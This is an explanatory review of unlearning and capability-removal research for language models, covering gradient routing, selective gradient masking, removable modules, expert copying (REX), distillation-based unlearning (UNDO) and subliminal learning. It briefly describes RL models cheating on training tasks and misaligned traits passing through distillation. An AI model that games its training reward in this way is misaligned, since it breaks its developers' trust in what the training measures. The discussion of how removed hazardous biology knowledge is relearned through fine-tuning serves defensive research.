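*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to confine a skill to part of a network. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that a story about forests, for example, changes only certain neurons. The mask affects only learning, so the network still uses all its parts to make predictions.

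Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons, used a method called gradient routing to direct what the model learned from the forest stories into them, and deleted these neurons after training. When every forest story was labeled, leaving those stories out of the training data made the ability harder to restore by retraining than gradient routing did. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than leaving out the labeled stories, although the model got worse at other stories.

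Surprisingly, routing helped with the unlabeled stories, even though training on them could change any weight. Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which they call absorption, is that training on the labeled stories first builds useful features in the extra neurons. These neurons then also help predict the unlabeled stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

A toy example shows the effect. Let *a* be what the extra neurons contribute and *b* what the rest of the network contributes, and suppose the right output is 1:

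prediction = a + b

Labeled examples have raised *a* to 0.9 while *b* is still 0. Training on unlabeled examples then only has to raise the prediction by 0.1, and since *a* and *b* affect the prediction equally, each rises by 0.05. Deleting the extra neurons leaves a prediction of 0.05. If the developer had filtered out the labeled examples instead, there would be no *a*, and the same unlabeled examples would have raised *b* to 1.

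Absorption works only if the extra neurons are active when the network reads unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design with two separate modules, one for labeled forest stories and one for everything else. The unlabeled forest stories went to the second module, which learned about forests in full, so deleting the first module didn't remove that knowledge from the network.

They also tried routing on a model with 700 million weights, using just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on biology papers (by 1.69). After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. This suggests the removal was fairly specific to biology, but retraining on two papers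 is a very weak attempt to restore the capability.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They set aside a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three classes:

| Training text | Parts active during prediction | Weights it may change |
|---|---|---|
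| Labeled as the unwanted subject | All | Only the designated part |
| Unlabeled | All | All |
| Labeled as other subjects | All but the designated part | All but the designated part |

After training, they set the designated weights to zero. Training on the text in the last row has already taught the rest of the network to work without those weights, so zeroing them should do less harm to its performance on other subjects.

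The earlier method blocked gradients partway through the network, which also changed the updates to other weights. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update.

To measure how much unlabeled text leaks into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the zeroing, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or 0.7%. Leakage for filtering is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

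Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish is easy to tell from English, and virology might leak more into a network that also has to learn the rest of biology.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They took a model trained with complete labels and measured how strongly new text would update each part if nothing were masked. The updates from Spanish text were mostly to the designated part, as expected if absorption occurs. However, Spanish text would update the remaining weights almost as strongly as English text, which doesn't fit well with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

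### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They took the topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, so some biology was bound to appear in articles labeled as other topics.

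The researchers compared SGTM with RMU and with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology, while the strict one also removed those labeled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data did.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens | Ratio to strict filtering |
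|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

The strictly filtered model is the closest here to a model that was never taught biology. Compared with it, the RMU model had a large head start in relearning and the SGTM model had none. The whole dataset contained only about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and relearning after SGTM took two thirds as much.

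The small gap between weak filtering and SGTM means little. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the two results may be one measurement apart. The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general knowledge, which could slow its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier versions of the filtered models that were about as weak at general knowledge as the SGTM model. In the later stages, the SGTM model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one.

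### What masking costs

Shilov and colleagues found that, on general knowledge, the SGTM model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 6% less computation (one part of the paper gives 5%). Filtering caused no such loss, because the filtered models used the time saved to train on other text and got better at it.

The loss in performance is larger for related subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the SGTM model matched an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. The figure was 7% for weak filtering and 67% for strict filtering, so SGTM preserved more of these subjects than strict filtering, which took the same amount of retraining to reverse.

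In principle, one training run could produce both a model for vetted researchers and a public version with its biology knowledge removed by zeroing the designated part. In the main experiment, though, the model was poor at biology even before zeroing, matching an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights reduced that shortfall to 30%, and zeroing the designated part still raised it to 88%.

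The Wikipedia model is tiny by current standards, too small for a useful score on WMDP. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted text. They expect that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with filtered models.

### Larger networks with removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion weights with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They could switch each module on or off after training. At every model size, switching a module off had much the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

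Their results also support absorption. They trained 800-million-weight models with half the labels missing, then measured how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict the unwanted subjects equally well. It would take 85% to match filtering and 60% to match the modules, and a lower figure means less of the unwanted ability remains. The modules clearly helped, but 60% is still a lot of leftover ability.

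Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, so their results can't show how well the models would resist relearning with the 92 million tokens used on Wikipedia. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights.

The same approach can remove unwanted behavior. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, confined cheating on training tasks to extra neurons and then deleted those neurons, in models of up to 32 billion weights.

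### Moving knowledge after training

These methods require a developer to choose the unwanted subjects before pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge in three already trained mixture-of-experts models of roughly 26 to 35 billion weights. Each layer in these models has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

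Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with ordinary text, and weaken the originals.
2. Train only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on ordinary text, while teaching the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

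| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. It seems that fine-tuning undid the suppression but could not restore what was lost with the copies. In Gemma 4, it undid only part of the suppression.

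Deleting the copies removed at most about a third of each model's advantage over guessing. The copies contained the knowledge, since putting them back into the treated Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But much of it also remained in the rest of the network, just as a leader who trains a successor still knows the job. Confining new learning to the copies doesn't erase knowledge already stored in the other weights. When Jin and colleagues used only SGTM's rule for hazardous text on Intern-S2, deleting the copies left the score at 68.4%.

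The paper's headline result is better than the one in the table. Qwen3.5 scores only 42.8% if the developer puts the copies back before fine-tuning and deletes them afterward. That helps a company that fine-tunes a model before releasing it. But someone who downloads the model doesn't have the copies, so the 63.0% is more relevant after release. Jin and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on biology text, which would be a stronger attack.

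### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues showed that a student starting from random weights has no head start in learning a capability if its teacher was never taught it. But a developer who had such a teacher wouldn't need to copy it, so Lee and colleagues' practical method, unlearn-and-distill, uses an ordinary unlearned model instead.

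The student has the same design as the teacher but starts with random weights. It learns to match the probability the teacher gives every possible next token, on text that includes the unwanted subject, such as Korean. The teacher may still have Korean in its weights, but if it gives every token about the same probability when it reads Korean text, the student has almost no Korean to learn from.

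Lee and colleagues tested this on Korean and on multiplication and division, with three unlearning methods. The students relearned the missing skill more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never learned it. Distillation took as many training steps as the original pretraining.

The quality of the student depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The maximum-entropy teacher scored 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the other students, but better than its teacher.

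*DUET* (2026) reports a similar problem with a teacher that gradient ascent had badly damaged. A student that copied everything this teacher did unlearned poorly and lost general knowledge. Copying only the teacher's behavior on the forget set worked better, but not as well as using a less damaged teacher.

### Damaging the network instead of replacing it

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They call this UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. After unlearning, every weight changes according to

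perturbed weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the random noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is completely random. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

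Suppose a weight is 0.5, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the random draw is 0.2. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. Lee and colleagues found that α had much more effect than β, and that shrinking without noise could also work.

A higher α slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55.

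At its strongest, UNDO made a removed capability as hard to restore as full retraining on perfectly filtered data did, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation. Filtering requires classifying every document, but UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because its unlearning step uses few examples and its distillation step can use unlabeled text.

The savings in computation are probably smaller than they sound. Lee and colleagues counted training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds roughly a third to the computation in each step. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the original model, which is reasonable only if the developer already has that model.

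### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

UNDO did less well on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, and relearning was slower than after unlearning alone. But accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 points. Taking that loss into account, UNDO was about as good as other methods designed to resist relearning.

They had to use a low α of 0.25, because the model didn't recover from heavier damage. Its general-knowledge score was originally 55%. After repair, it was 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35, and 25% at α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing.

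Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma. In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 had taken 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. A large company could afford that, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

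### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Distillation can also transmit traits that the teacher's outputs don't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and other researchers described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, outlined in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, then fine-tune a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student may then show the same trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that misaligned behavior can spread this way too.

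The effect depends on the student's starting weights. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it does not appear when the teacher and student come from different original models. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student have the original weights and the teacher have those weights plus a small change d, which produces the trait. Let J describe how the outputs on some piece of text respond to small changes in the weights. The outputs then differ by about J·d, and a training step of size η that reduces the difference moves the student by η × Jᵀ·J·d. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

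d · (η × Jᵀ·J·d) = η × ‖J·d‖²

This can't be negative, whatever the text is about, so a small step toward the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it a little closer. The argument fails for a student that starts from unrelated weights, because its difference from the teacher is large and has nothing to do with the trait.

This calculation covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies longer training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and attributes the effect there to updates that keep pointing toward the teacher's trait.

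The effect may be weak in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that it depends on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and that it disappears when all the weights are trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds it less reliable in that case. Its explanation is that the student learns to add a fixed vector to its activations, and that this vector has the same meaning only in closely related models.

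This is mostly reassuring for unlearn-and-distill. The student starts from random weights unrelated to the teacher's, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a hidden capability to pass to it. Lee and colleagues' student models relearned slowly, which fits this, though the researchers didn't set out to test for subliminal learning.

UNDO is more exposed to subliminal learning because its student is a damaged copy of the teacher. If shrinking is the only damage, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by α times the teacher's weights. Matching the teacher's outputs on harmless text could therefore pull the student back toward the teacher's weights, including those that still hold the suppressed capability. The calculation is reliable only for small differences, so this risk applies mainly when α is low. Low values of α did give less protection in Lee and colleagues' tests, but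 a low α also leaves more of the old network in the student, which could explain the result without subliminal learning.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an unlearned teacher passes on its hidden capability in this way. One could distill the same unlearned teacher into two students, one starting from random weights and the other from the teacher's weights from early in pretraining, before it learned the unwanted skill. If the second student relearned the skill faster, one could check whether the teacher was responsible by training a third student from the same early weights, but with a teacher that was never taught the skill.

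Egan and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't require knowing what the hidden trait is. They compare the weight changes produced by training on several sets of the teacher's outputs. The task-specific changes vary, but a hidden trait should push the weights in the same direction each time, so they can find and remove that direction. They tested this on traits such as a preference for some animal, but a suppressed skill in virology may not leave such a consistent mark.

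### Testing prediction 3

Prediction 3 was that a capability stays absent longer if it never formed, or if the network was rebuilt without it, than if it was suppressed. The prediction would have been wrong if networks with the capability suppressed, and with the same low scores, had relearned it just as slowly.

Unlearn-and-distill comes closest to this test, because the student learns to match its teacher's outputs. The two perform about equally badly on the unwanted skill, but the suppressed teacher relearns it faster. This confirms the prediction for rebuilding, at least in models of 100 to 300 million weights. The Wikipedia experiment supports the prediction for capabilities built to be cut out, since keeping biology out of most of the network worked as well as keeping it out of the training data.

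UNDO shows that rebuilding is a matter of degree, rather than all or nothing as in the prediction. The more of the old network Lee and colleagues discarded, the longer the removal lasted. REX is also an intermediate case, because only the knowledge removed along with the copies seemed not to return.

SGTM is designed to make a network depend on one designated part for a capability, much as Price saw Shining Path depend on one leader. It does this by keeping the rest of the network from learning the capability. REX starts much later, when other parts of the network can already perform it.

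The evidence for the largest models is still indirect. Jin and colleagues had no version of their models that had never been taught the capability, so they could show that REX outlasted ordinary unlearning but not how much of a head start the treated models still had in relearning it.
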